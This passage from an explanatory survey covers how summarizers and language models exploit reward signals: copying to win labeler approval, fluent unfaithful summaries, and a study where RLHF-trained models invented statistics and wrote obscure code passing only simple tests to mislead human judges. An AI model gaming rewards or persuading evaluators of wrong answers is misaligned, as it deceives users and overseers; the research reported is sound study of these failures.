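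A second policy, trained first to imitate human summaries and then on human choices, copied whole sentences only 30 percent of the time on news. It scored 40.1 on ROUGE-1, against 37.4 for the copying policy, so ROUGE would have discouraged the copying. But labelers preferred the copying policy on 74 percent of articles.

### Accurate, or merely easy to check?

Ziegler and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They told labelers to penalize information that did not appear in the text, but did not mention copying. GPT-2 already copied some of the time, and those summaries tended to be accurate, so training reinforced copying.

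The researchers checked the accuracy of each model's summaries on 30 texts from each dataset. Their counts allow a rough test of this explanation. Suppose labelers always choose the accurate summary when only one of two is accurate, and otherwise choose at random. If the copying policy is accurate with probability a and its rival with probability b, the policy should win

1/2 + (a − b)/2

of the comparisons. The table sets this prediction beside the labelers' actual choices. The copying policy was accurate on 26 of 30 Reddit posts and 29 of 30 news articles.

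| Rival model | Dataset | Rival's accurate summaries | Predicted wins for copying policy | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | TL;DR | 6 of 30 | 83% | 96% |
| GPT-2 before training | CNN/Daily Mail | 6 of 30 | 88% | 91% |
| Imitation only | TL;DR | 8 of 30 | 80% | 97% |
| Imitation only | CNN/Daily Mail | 19 of 30 | 67% | 80% |
| Imitation, then human choices | TL;DR | 11 of 30 | 75% | 80% |
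| Imitation, then human choices | CNN/Daily Mail | 20 of 30 | 65% | 74% |

Accuracy alone could account for more than half of the copying policy's advantage in every row. The samples are small, and real labelers would weigh other qualities too. But the labelers had a good reason to prefer copied text, because these models' paraphrases often swapped names or merged sentences that did not belong together.

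The explanation fails for the human references. On TL;DR, even if every reference had contained an error, the formula would predict a 93 percent win rate for the policy, but the policy won 96 percent of the time. On news, about 71 percent of the references would have to be inaccurate to produce the policy's 84 percent win rate.

Their second explanation is that labelers looked mainly for copying because it was quick to check. Finding a sentence in the source takes seconds, while judging a paraphrase requires reading and understanding both texts. The online setup made these labelers hard to catch in time, since the reward model might already have trained on their labels before Scale identified them as poor workers.

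The agreement figures fit this account. The researchers say that when choosing the best of four TL;DR summaries, they agreed with labelers 46 percent of the time and with each other about 60 percent, where chance would give 25 percent. A table in their appendix instead gives 38 percent for agreement between researchers and labelers, and 46 percent between two labelers. By either figure, the labelers were applying a different standard or taking less care. But the researchers measured agreement on summaries from the original GPT-2, which copied much less than the trained policy, so the low figures don't show that copying caused the disagreement. Nobody recorded how the labelers reached their decisions.

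Length may also have contributed. The policy's summaries were 55 to 75 tokens long, while Reddit users often summarize their posts in a single line. Labelers who simply wanted more information would also have preferred the policy's summaries.

Whatever the causes, this failure differed from the nonsense that ROUGE training produced. The labelers preferred what the policy wrote, so the reward model had learned their choices fairly well. The error was that those choices didn't match the researchers' idea of a good summary, and a more accurate reward model would have reproduced it.

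### What changed by 2020

Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team at OpenAI, instead trained only on Reddit posts, started from a policy that already imitated human summaries, and supervised their labelers closely. They also collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, which gave them time to check the work.

Training on human choices no longer consistently increased copying. Of the word pairs in the larger policy's summaries, 46 percent also appeared in the posts, slightly less than the 49 percent for the imitation model it started from. The smaller policy's figure was 53 percent, slightly more than its starting model's.

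Since everything changed at once, these results can't show which change mattered most. The earlier project is a better test of the starting model, because both of its policies learned from the choices of the same labeling service. Starting from a model trained by imitation cut whole-sentence copying from 71 to 6 percent on TL;DR and from 98 to 30 percent on news. The KL penalty probably helped, since it penalizes a policy that starts by paraphrasing for shifting to copying. But those labelers still preferred the copying policy when they saw both, so the better starting point had reduced copying without changing their preference for it.

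The new labelers did judge differently, at least on Reddit posts. Simple extractive baselines did poorly with them on TL;DR, where the earlier labelers had chosen lead-3 over the human summaries 97 percent of the time. This is the best evidence that the first group had been taking a shortcut, but it isn't conclusive, because Stiennon and colleagues had also removed the shortest references, which were usually poor.

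Even careful judges mildly prefer summaries that copy more. In pairs of summaries from the smaller imitation model, labelers chose the one with more copied text 58 percent of the time, and the researchers did so 62 percent of the time. The larger reward model favored it in 56 percent of such pairs, so it had not exaggerated this preference, although it had exaggerated the one for length.

When the researchers had the larger reward model score a post's title and the same title written twice, it wrongly gave the doubled title the higher score about 42 percent of the time. The smaller reward model made this mistake in 15 percent of cases.

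On news, the trained labelers, like the earlier ones, rated lead-3 above the CNN/Daily Mail references, giving it an average of 6.23 out of 7 for overall quality, compared with 5.54. Lead-3 was about 50 percent longer, but its score was still slightly higher, at 5.68, after a regression adjusted for length.

The researchers suspected an error and read a sample of 143 comparisons. In 20 of them, labelers had rated lead-3 at least three points above the reference. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, often because the journalist had written the bullet points for readers who had already seen the headline. Ten contained information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers were mostly right and that the bullet points were doubtful references.

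On Reddit posts, the first labelers' liking for lead-3 looks like poor judgment, perhaps combined with poor references. On news it was largely justified, and a model that imitated the references perfectly would have written worse summaries than one that copied the article's first three sentences.

### When copied sentences mislead

A true sentence can mislead when it is copied without its context, even though the case for copying rests on accuracy. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, examined 1,600 summaries that 16 extractive systems had made from 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Two annotators checked each summary for five kinds of problem and found at least one in 30.3 percent of the summaries.

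| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A word such as "he" or "that" points to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| Such a word points to nothing, or could point to several things | 15.4% |
| A linking word or fragment creates a false connection | 1.1% |
| A linking word or fragment lacks the context it needs | 10.7% |
| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% |

One article reports that most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest but leave thousands of pounds of trash behind, which is why an Indian army team plans a cleanup. One summarizer kept the sentence about failed climbs and the one that begins "That's why", but dropped the mention of trash between them. A reader would think the team was going because most climbers fail. Another summarizer joined a fragment about the deaths of more than 200 climbers to one about cleaning up trash, so the climbers seem to have died while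 cleaning.

The 30.3 percent figure uses a broad definition of unfaithfulness. Only the wrong references and false connections introduce claims the source doesn't support, and these affected at most about 5 percent of summaries. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 30 percent of abstractive summaries on the same dataset contained unsupported statements. Copying therefore introduced unsupported claims much less often than the paraphrasing of those years, though it didn't eliminate them.

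The risk also depends on how a system selects sentences. Lead-3 had the fewest problems because it keeps an article's opening sentences together. Two "oracle" systems had the most problems in the study. They are given the human reference and choose the passages from the article that maximize ROUGE, which measures word overlap with that reference. They often took passages from the middle of an article without the text those passages referred to, which made the summaries misleading.

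Automatic checks mostly missed these errors. Zhang and colleagues correlated several metrics with the number of problem types annotators had found in each summary. ROUGE and three metrics designed to detect unfaithful summaries had correlations of 0.17 or less. Two of those three check a summary piece by piece against the source, so every copied piece passes. BERTScore reached 0.37, and a new metric that checks for changes of tone and for pronouns and linking words cut off from their original context reached 0.54.

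A labeler who judges a summary by searching for its sentences in the article would make the same mistake as these metrics. Reward models may do somewhat better. Stiennon and colleagues tested theirs on the first three sentences of a post, in original and shuffled order, and the larger model scored the original higher 76 percent of the time. But shuffling is a more obvious fault than a missing sentence, and the model still failed to penalize it in about a quarter of cases.

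### Copying in current models

Today's general-purpose reward models score answers to questions and requests, where the nearest equivalent of copying is repeating the user's words. Shinoda and colleagues measured this in 2026 as the share of an answer's tokens that also appear in the prompt. They used three reward models to score five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer had more overlap with the prompt than the lowest-scoring one in 55 to 56 percent of cases, where 50 percent would mean no preference. It had more bold text in 65 to 67 percent of cases.

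Training on these choices hardly changed the overlap. One language model's average started at 0.27 and ended between 0.27 and 0.29, while its answers grew 16 to 26 percent longer. Repeating the prompt is evidently not an easy way to get a high score from these reward models, and length is a bigger problem.

Weak judges can still reward copying. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes policies trained against a 3-billion-parameter language model that judged their replies. Some learned tricks such as repeating recent turns of the conversation word for word, writing very long replies and asking needless questions. Filters stopped some of the simpler tricks, but a reward based on length led to new ones. All of the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model not used in the training. The paper doesn't report how common the repetition was.

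Summarizers still copy more than people do, though far less than the 2019 policy did. *Not too long do read* (2025) compared summaries of scientific abstracts by language models and researchers, and found that every model introduced fewer new n-grams than the researchers did. Developers can reduce the difference by choosing different training examples. In *SCURank* (2026), small models trained on summaries from several large language models had lower coverage and density than models with ordinary training, which brought them closer to human writers.

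However, more copying can sometimes improve a summary. *BLooP* (2026) describes a method that makes a language model more likely to reuse word pairs from the source as it writes. The summaries became somewhat less abstractive and substantially more faithful, and human raters found them just as readable. The right amount of copying depends on how reliably a model can paraphrase, and penalizing all copying would remove some of the accuracy that made copying attractive to labelers.

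### A failure that mostly receded

Wholesale copying carried over from ROUGE-era summarizers to the first policy trained on human choices, where it was more extreme. It has since become much less common. Better reward models explain only part of the decline. Much of it came from using policies that could already paraphrase well and tasks on which copying the opening doesn't work. A developer who trains a weak model with hurried raters or a small LLM judge could probably make copying common again.

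Copying is much easier to detect than most other flaws because a program can compare a text exactly with its source. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy that had respectable ROUGE scores and beat human writers on up to 96 percent of texts. They found out how by counting the sentences it had copied.

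## Fluent text that misstates its source

Sentences copied from the source seldom introduce false claims, but a system that writes its own sentences can get a name, a date or a cause wrong, and the result may still read well.

A summary is faithful if the source supports every claim in it, whether or not those claims are true. If an article about the London mayoral election never mentions the year, a summary that correctly adds "2016" is unfaithful. If the article gives the wrong number of votes, a summary that repeats the error is still faithful. How fluently a summary is written doesn't determine whether it is faithful or true.

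Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, use "hallucination" for any part of a summary that the source doesn't support. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source, for example by giving one candidate's title to another. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the source lacks. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are true and improve the summary, but acknowledge that researchers disagree about this. Whether to accept such additions surely depends on the reader. Adding a correct year helps someone skimming the news, but a lawyer who asks for a contract summary wants only what the contract contains.

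### One-sentence summaries of BBC news

Maynez and colleagues studied XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles that uses each article's introductory sentence as the reference summary. Copying from the article works badly on this task, so systems have to paraphrase.

For each of 500 articles, the researchers collected five summaries, four from neural systems and one from the BBC. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in every summary. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common. The table gives percentages of summaries, except for ROUGE-1.

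| Summarizer | ROUGE-1 | Intrinsic hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination | Either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System of See and colleagues | 30.0 | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| Convolutional network | 30.9 | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 32.3 | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| Transformer started from BERT | 38.4 | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| BBC journalists | – | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |

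Every system misstated its source in more than 70 percent of its summaries. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative vote to stand for mayor of London. In the summary from See and colleagues' system, his first name was Nigel, he led a different party and he had already become mayor.

The journalists' sentences contained unsupported material about as often as the machines' summaries did. The journalists wrote them as introductions and drew on what they already knew, so the additions were presumably true, though nobody checked. A system that imitates such sentences learns to add details without the background knowledge to get them right. When annotators looked up the machines' unfaithful summaries in Wikipedia and Google, they found few of them true. The system that started from BERT had the best record, but only 7.8 percent of all its summaries were unfaithful but true.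 A summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed, so the remaining unfaithful summaries probably include some disputed cases as well as errors.

These rates come from small systems on a task that almost encourages invention, so they don't show how often current models misstate a source. The lasting finding is that these systems got respectable ROUGE scores despite misstating their sources.

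### Why ROUGE missed the errors

An invented news item reads, "Ruiz told the committee on Friday that Lund had taken money from the sailing club. Lund denied it." If the reference summary is the item's first sentence and a system outputs "Lund told the committee on Friday that Ruiz had taken money from the sailing club," the output swaps the accuser and the accused but still scores 1.00 on ROUGE-1, 0.79 on ROUGE-2 and 0.87 on ROUGE-L.

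ROUGE also compares a summary only with a reference, not with the source. In XSum, most references are themselves unfaithful to the source, so a system can score higher by guessing the same unsupported detail as the journalist who wrote the reference, and lower by leaving it out.

Maynez and colleagues found that, across individual summaries, ROUGE-1 correlated at only 0.20 with faithfulness and 0.13 with factual truth. BERTScore did no better, at 0.19 and 0.12. Of the four systems, the one that started from BERT had both the highest ROUGE score and the largest share of faithful summaries. It beat the system of See and colleagues by 8.4 points on ROUGE-1, but by only 2.2 points in its share of faithful summaries. The system of See and colleagues had the lowest ROUGE-1 score of the four and the second-highest share of faithful summaries.

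### Checking by entailment and by questions

Researchers responded with two families of automatic checks, both of which compare the summary with its source instead of a reference.

The first method uses textual entailment. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. Developers train a classifier on pairs of sentences that people have labeled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, where neutral means that the first sentence neither supports nor rules out the second. To check a summary, they give the classifier the source as the first text and the summary as the second, and use the probability it assigns to entailment as the faithfulness score.

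The correct label for the summary with the swapped names is neutral, because Ruiz accused Lund but Lund could also have accused Ruiz. A check that penalizes only contradictions would pass the summary. So would a classifier that relies too much on shared words, since the two sentences contain exactly the same words. Even when the classifier gets the label right, its score doesn't show which words are wrong. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* makes a related criticism of FactCC, a well-known check of this kind. FactCC labels each sentence as supported or unsupported, so a loose paraphrase that fails the test gets the same label as a complete fabrication.

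The second family uses question answering. One program picks out phrases in the summary, such as names and dates, and writes a question that each phrase answers. Another program answers the same questions from the source. The score is the share of questions on which the two answers match. For the invented example, the questions might be these:

| Question written from the summary | Answer in the summary | Answer from the source |
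|---|---|---|
| Who spoke to the committee? | Lund | Ruiz |
| Who had taken the money? | Ruiz | Lund |
| When did Lund speak to the committee? | Friday | Friday |
| Where did Ruiz take the money from? | The sailing club | The sailing club |

The first two questions reveal the error and show where it is. The last two presuppose the false claim, but an answering program that looks for a likely date or place will find one in the source and report a match. The summary therefore gets half marks even though it reverses an accusation, and it would score higher if more of the questions were about dates and places.

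Neither check distinguishes true additions from false ones. If the summary called Lund an Olympic sailor and the source didn't mention it, the claim would fail both checks whether or not it was true. A summary that correctly reported Ruiz's accusation but left out Lund's denial would pass both. Questions written from the source instead of the summary can detect such an omission, and Scialom and colleagues built their reward from such questions.

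Maynez and colleagues tried both approaches on their annotated summaries. Entailment had a correlation of 0.43 with faithfulness, about twice that of ROUGE, even though the classifier was trained on pairs of single sentences and applied to whole articles. Question answering reached only 0.04. Many of the generated questions repeated the summary's mistakes, as in the last two rows of the table. In one summary, a coal mine collapsed because of the loss of a coal mine. The program generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer it found in the article, "coal", matched the summary. The researchers expected better question writing to help, so their result is stronger evidence against that version of the check than against using question answering at all.

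A simpler test, which checks only whether the names in a summary occur in the source, would give the swapped summary a perfect score. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a method that replaces unsupported names with names from the source, and reports that wrong replacements turned extrinsic errors into intrinsic ones. The method had particular trouble when the source contained no correct replacement. An accurate summary can also fail this kind of test. One system correctly wrote that three fugitives were involved in an incident, although the word "three" did not appear in the article.

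### Rewarding faithfulness

A check that needs no reference summary can also be used as a reward. Two papers from 2018 and 2019 had already trained summarizers on rewards based on entailment and question answering, but Maynez and colleagues point out that neither measured whether the summaries became more faithful.

The researchers ran a small test, a kind of best-of-4, in which the entailment classifier chose among the four systems' summaries for each article. They compared its choices with the output of the best system alone.

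| Summaries | ROUGE-1 | Faithful | Faithful, or unfaithful but true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system alone | 38.4% | 26.9% | 34.7% |
| Chosen by entailment | 35.9% | 31.5% | 38.6% |
| Chosen by a classifier also trained on faithfulness labels | 37.3% | 31.7% | 38.8% |

Choosing among the summaries from four systems raised faithfulness by almost 5 points but lowered ROUGE-1. The drop isn't clear evidence of lost content, because three of the systems had much lower ROUGE scores than the fourth. Over two thirds of the chosen summaries were still unfaithful, since selection can't help when all four candidates are unfaithful.

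Under stronger optimization, a policy can earn a perfect entailment score by copying the article's first sentence, which always follows from the article. Maynez and colleagues therefore recommend pairing entailment with a reference-based measure such as ROUGE, which at least penalizes a summary for missing the reference's content.

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) describes a reward meant to avoid penalizing true additions to the source. A classifier sorts the names in a summary by whether the source supports them and whether they are factual, and the summarizer trains on rewards for factuality. The evaluation also counts how many of the summary's n-grams are new, which is a sensible precaution against copying. But it measures faithfulness with other automatic tools, including one based on question answering. If these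 tools share a weakness with the reward, a summarizer that exploits it could appear to improve.

Another approach changes the summarizer instead of the reward. In *Focus Attention*, Aralikatte, Narayan and colleagues (2021) made the summarizer favor words related to the article. For one model, the entailment score rose from 39.1 to 41.3, and the score from an evaluator trained on the annotations of Maynez and colleagues rose from 21.5 to 22.7. These gains are modest, but ROUGE-1 also improved slightly, whereas ROUGE fell in the work described above. Aralikatte and colleagues also found that methods for producing more varied summaries often made them less faithful. This matters for best-of-N and reinforcement learning, which both need varied samples to choose from.

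### What a learned reward notices

Reward models give some reason for optimism. Stiennon and colleagues' larger model learned, without any labels for faithfulness, to almost always reject summaries that reversed people's roles. It would very probably have caught the accusation against Ruiz.

But a reversed summary can sound odd even to someone who hasn't read the source. Two other tests by Stiennon and colleagues used changes that sound natural. In the first, they added "What should I do?" to reference summaries of posts from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, so the question misrepresented the posts. The smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two thirds of the time, and the larger one did so about a quarter of the time. Many other posts in the dataset do ask for advice, which may be why the models sometimes favored summaries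 with the added question.

The second test used the labelers' small edits. One summary described a friend who smashed the writer's phone after seeing a picture of a tarantula, and concluded that the writer had lost a good friend. When a labeler changed "friend" to "phone", the larger reward model's score for the summary fell by 0.64. Losing a friend is the more natural ending, but apparently not the one in the post. Such errors were occasional, and the model scored most of these edits correctly. Both cases suggest that reward models are better at detecting implausible claims than unsupported ones, and that a capable policy's errors are mostly unsupported claims.

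### How assertive wording hides errors

A reward model can learn to penalize false statements only if the people who supply its training data notice them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether people do. They collected 900 texts, mostly written by language models, that summarized news articles, described products or explained how to do something. One group of crowd workers marked ten kinds of error, and another gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5.

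In a regression of the overall scores on the errors, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did inconsistency with the material in the request, which for a summary means unfaithfulness. Workers also agreed with each other less about factual errors, which take work to check, than about refusals, which are obvious at a glance (0.64 against 0.94 on a standard measure of agreement).

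In a second experiment, the models were given hidden instructions to write in different styles. One was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar, and another was to be authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers marked the errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers carefully checked about 300 themselves. The table gives the percentage of outputs with each error, excluding refusals.

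| Style | Factual errors, crowd workers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowd workers | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Normal | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

The crowd workers ranked the styles in reverse order, reporting the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, which had the most. The researchers' own sample had only about 60 outputs per style, and they knew what they were testing, so the exact rates are uncertain. But even though the workers were told to look up facts, they missed most factual errors in ordinary text and about 90% in assertive text.

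The cautious outputs had fewer factual errors partly because they were shorter and contained fewer claims. The same instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 percent. A reward that counted only errors would favor summaries that leave out detail, so a reward can't measure only faithfulness or only coverage.

Assertiveness and overall quality scores correlated at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues caution that better answers may simply sound more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. That comparison is only suggestive, because the models differed in many other ways.

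### Training that raises approval without raising correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect of training directly, by having people judge a model's answers before and after it learned from a reward based on human feedback. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs. Its reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest available tests and 0 otherwise, because people in a pilot study usually judged programs by running a few simple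 tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. The researchers paid them more for correct judgments. Each task had 250 questions with known correct answers.

| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs that people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
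| People's error rate, before and after training | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that people approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. With the specific reward, people judging the trained model did worse than chance. Yet the programmers put in slightly more effort with the trained model, spending longer on its programs and writing more tests.

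After training, the models were better at defending wrong answers. Both the original and the trained question-answering models invented evidence, but the original model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Its arguments also sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model argued consistently and gave convincing details. In a question about open-access publishing, it invented statistics about the benefit to national economies, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' simple tests.

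This is a severe test because nobody can read a 5,000-token passage carefully in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely on the argument. Labelers comparing two short summaries of a Reddit post can check them much more easily. But people who judge long reports or summaries of whole books, or who work in a hurry, are closer to the position of these evaluators.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models did become more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Reinforcement learning by itself therefore didn't cause the problem. The policy learned to persuade because a persuasive wrong answer could earn the same reward as a correct one.

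Paulus and colleagues could tell from reading their model's summaries that training on ROUGE had made them much worse. But a developer who reads a few persuasive wrong answers may conclude that the training worked.

### Reward models that favor confidence

Reward models can also reward stated confidence when the content of an answer is unchanged. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of responses from a benchmark for reward models and appended a random confidence score to each, from 0 to 3 for low confidence and from 7 to 10 for high. When the two responses were otherwise identical, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the one with high confidence, even for responses that people had rejected.

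In 2026, Fein and colleagues tested how reward models score answers that express uncertainty in words. A sensible reward model would rank a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one. All the models they tested scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6 percent on average.

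The bias seems to be against doubt more than in favor of emphasis. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with strengthening words, such as "certainly", 0.82. In the human preference data, strengthening words were slightly more common in the rejected texts. Raters disliked hedges, and the reward model learned to penalize them. This is a problem for summarization because a faithful summary must preserve the source's uncertainty. A summary that drops "may" from "The drug may reduce pain" misreports the source.

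Leng and colleagues also tried to repair the reward. They measured calibration error, the gap between how confident a model claims to be and how often it is right. To calculate it, they group answers by stated confidence, take the gap in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. These are the errors of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of questions:

| Training | Common sense | Common misconceptions | Professional knowledge |
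|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.208 | 0.461 | 0.431 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.173 | 0.425 | 0.408 |
| Ordinary reward, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.222 | 0.548 | 0.495 |
| Reward model retrained on confidence scores | 0.121 | 0.399 | 0.385 |
| Reward adjusted for confidence | 0.046 | 0.349 | 0.332 |

Ordinary training did no harm to calibration in these three tests, and even helped a little. The damage appeared when the policy had to state its confidence during training and the reward model could see the number. The best repair adjusts the reward with the formula

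adjusted reward = r + 2(r − average)(s − 0.5)

where r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and the average is taken over recent answers. If an answer scores 1 point above average, stating a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to its reward, and stating 0.1 subtracts 0.8. For an answer 1 point below average, the signs are reversed.

The formula treats an above-average score as a sign of a good answer. If the reward model scores a persuasive falsehood too highly, the policy earns extra reward for high confidence in it. The fix therefore trains the policy to match its confidence to the reward model's scores, which improves calibration only to the extent that those scores are correct.

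Developers can avoid this dependence when a program can check the answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several such rewards on mathematics problems. A 3-billion-parameter model rewarded only for correct answers became overconfident, because claiming certainty carried no penalty. Rewards based on the Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, produced well-calibrated models. Summaries have no answer key, so a person or an automated evaluator must first judge whether the source supports them.

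### How well language models check summaries

General language models are an obvious candidate for that job. In October 2025, Gehrmann tested them on 7,793 test examples from SEAHORSE, a collection of more than 100,000 human judgments of summaries in several languages. Gehrmann gave the models the human annotators' instructions and asked whether the source supported each summary.

A metric trained on other judgments from the same collection correlated at 0.59 with the human labels. None of the prompted models exceeded 0.50, although they included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest models of the time. The best prompted models still outperformed a general entailment model, so prompting is useful where nobody has collected training labels.

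The comparison may be unfair to the language models. Gehrmann warns that some of the gap could come from annotation artifacts, which are regularities in how these particular annotators labeled the data. The dedicated metric could learn these regularities from thousands of examples, whereas the prompted models received only the instructions.

The agreement figures support this caution. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89 percent of the summaries, while the human annotators agreed on 73 percent. The prompted models matched the human label 70 to 74 percent of the time, about as often as a second annotator would. These figures imply that GPT-5 and Gemini both contradicted the human label on 21 to 24 percent of the summaries. The models may have made the same mistakes, or the labels may have been wrong, and only carefully rereading those summaries could show which. Other studies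 have reached conflicting conclusions about whether language models can beat dedicated metrics, and newer models may do better.

An unreliable judge also makes it hard to measure how often good summarizers misstate their sources. Suppose that 5 percent of a model's summaries are unfaithful, and that a judge catches 70 percent of those but also flags 10 percent of the faithful ones. The reported rate will be 13 percent, and nearly three quarters of the flagged summaries will be faithful. If the model improves until only 1 percent are unfaithful, the reported rate falls only to 10.6 percent. As summarizers improve, false alarms make up more of the published hallucination rate. Rates from different judges are therefore not comparable, and a policy trained to lower such a rate may mostly learn to avoid whatever triggers false alarms, including legitimate paraphrase and detail.

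### A failure that became harder to see

Summaries trained against reward models can still misstate their sources, as those trained against ROUGE did, but for a different reason. ROUGE missed false statements because it didn't compare summaries with the source. A reward model that has access to the source catches many crude errors, but it learns what counts as an error from people who often don't have time to check. Training against it can then produce text that persuades those same people, so their ratings are no longer a reliable test of whether the summaries have improved.

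The remedy from summarization that holds up best is to score faithfulness to the source separately, instead of assuming that overall preference judgments capture it. This score is easier to trust when it covers one claim at a time. It also needs to be paired with a measure of coverage, or the policy can score well by writing very little.

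## Human ratings as an imperfect measure of quality

Researchers test ROUGE, reward models and LLM judges by how well they agree with human judgment. That judgment can be a rater's preference after a quick reading, or a trained rater's conclusion after checking a summary against its source. Neither measures whether the summary is useful to its reader. A lawyer may like a clear summary of a contract, and a colleague may confirm every sentence in it, but the summary fails if it omits the clause that later leads to a lawsuit. Evaluations seldom measure usefulness in this sense, and many don't make clear how much checking their raters did.

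### Crowd workers and experts

For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had two groups rate the same summaries, which 16 neural systems had written for 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Five crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated each summary, and so did three experts who had written papers or a thesis on summarization. Each crowd worker had at least 10,000 approved tasks. Both groups saw the article, followed the same instructions and scored coherence, faithfulness, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5.

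The correlation between the experts' and the crowd workers' average scores for each summary was close to zero. Three summaries of an article about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover show how the two groups differed. In each cell, the experts' average comes first and the crowd workers' second.

| Summary | Coherence | Faithfulness | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
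| Accurate and well written | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 |
| Confuses people and facts | 2.7 / 3.2 | 2.0 / 3.4 | 4.7 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 4.0 |
| Accurate but repetitive | 3.3 / 3.0 | 5.0 / 3.2 | 1.7 / 2.8 | 4.3 / 3.2 |

The second summary describes the incident as "caught on a manhole cover", and the third as "caught on camera camera camera". The experts lowered the score for the quality that each mistake affected. The crowd workers gave middling scores to everything, and even rated the repetitive summary as less faithful than the one with false statements. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that the workers formed one overall impression and based all four scores on it.

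The near-zero correlation probably exaggerates the difference between the experts and the crowd workers. The experts gave most systems more than 4.6 for faithfulness and fluency, so there was little variation for the crowd workers' scores to match. Still, the examples show that the crowd workers missed obvious errors.

A researcher who looked only at agreement within each group would have wrongly trusted the crowd workers over the experts. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts.

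The experts then reviewed scores that differed from a colleague's by more than two points. They could see and discuss each other's scores, and their alpha rose to 0.71. Part of this rise is automatic, since the experts were invited to resolve their largest disagreements. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure could also pull scores toward the average. But it lets an expert who overlooked an error correct the score. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) describes a similar second round for summaries of product reviews, in which three experienced raters reconsidered any scores two or more points apart.

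Careful screening may make crowd workers more reliable, but it adds to the cost. *UniSumEval* (2024) accepted only workers who answered all ten questions on a qualification test correctly, and spent more than $30,000 on 2,025 summaries, or about $15 each. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) cites a survey in which only 7 of 71 papers on human evaluation of summaries described any quality control. Readers of the other 64 can't tell whether the raters worked more like experts or crowd workers.

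### Preferences that ROUGE gets backward

Crowd workers can still report what they like, and Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) asked them to in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*. Three people read each of 200 recent articles from CNN and the BBC and chose the best and worst of three summaries. The researchers told the raters to mark down factual errors but gave them no definition of a good summary. The raters had to imagine what they would want to see while browsing the web.

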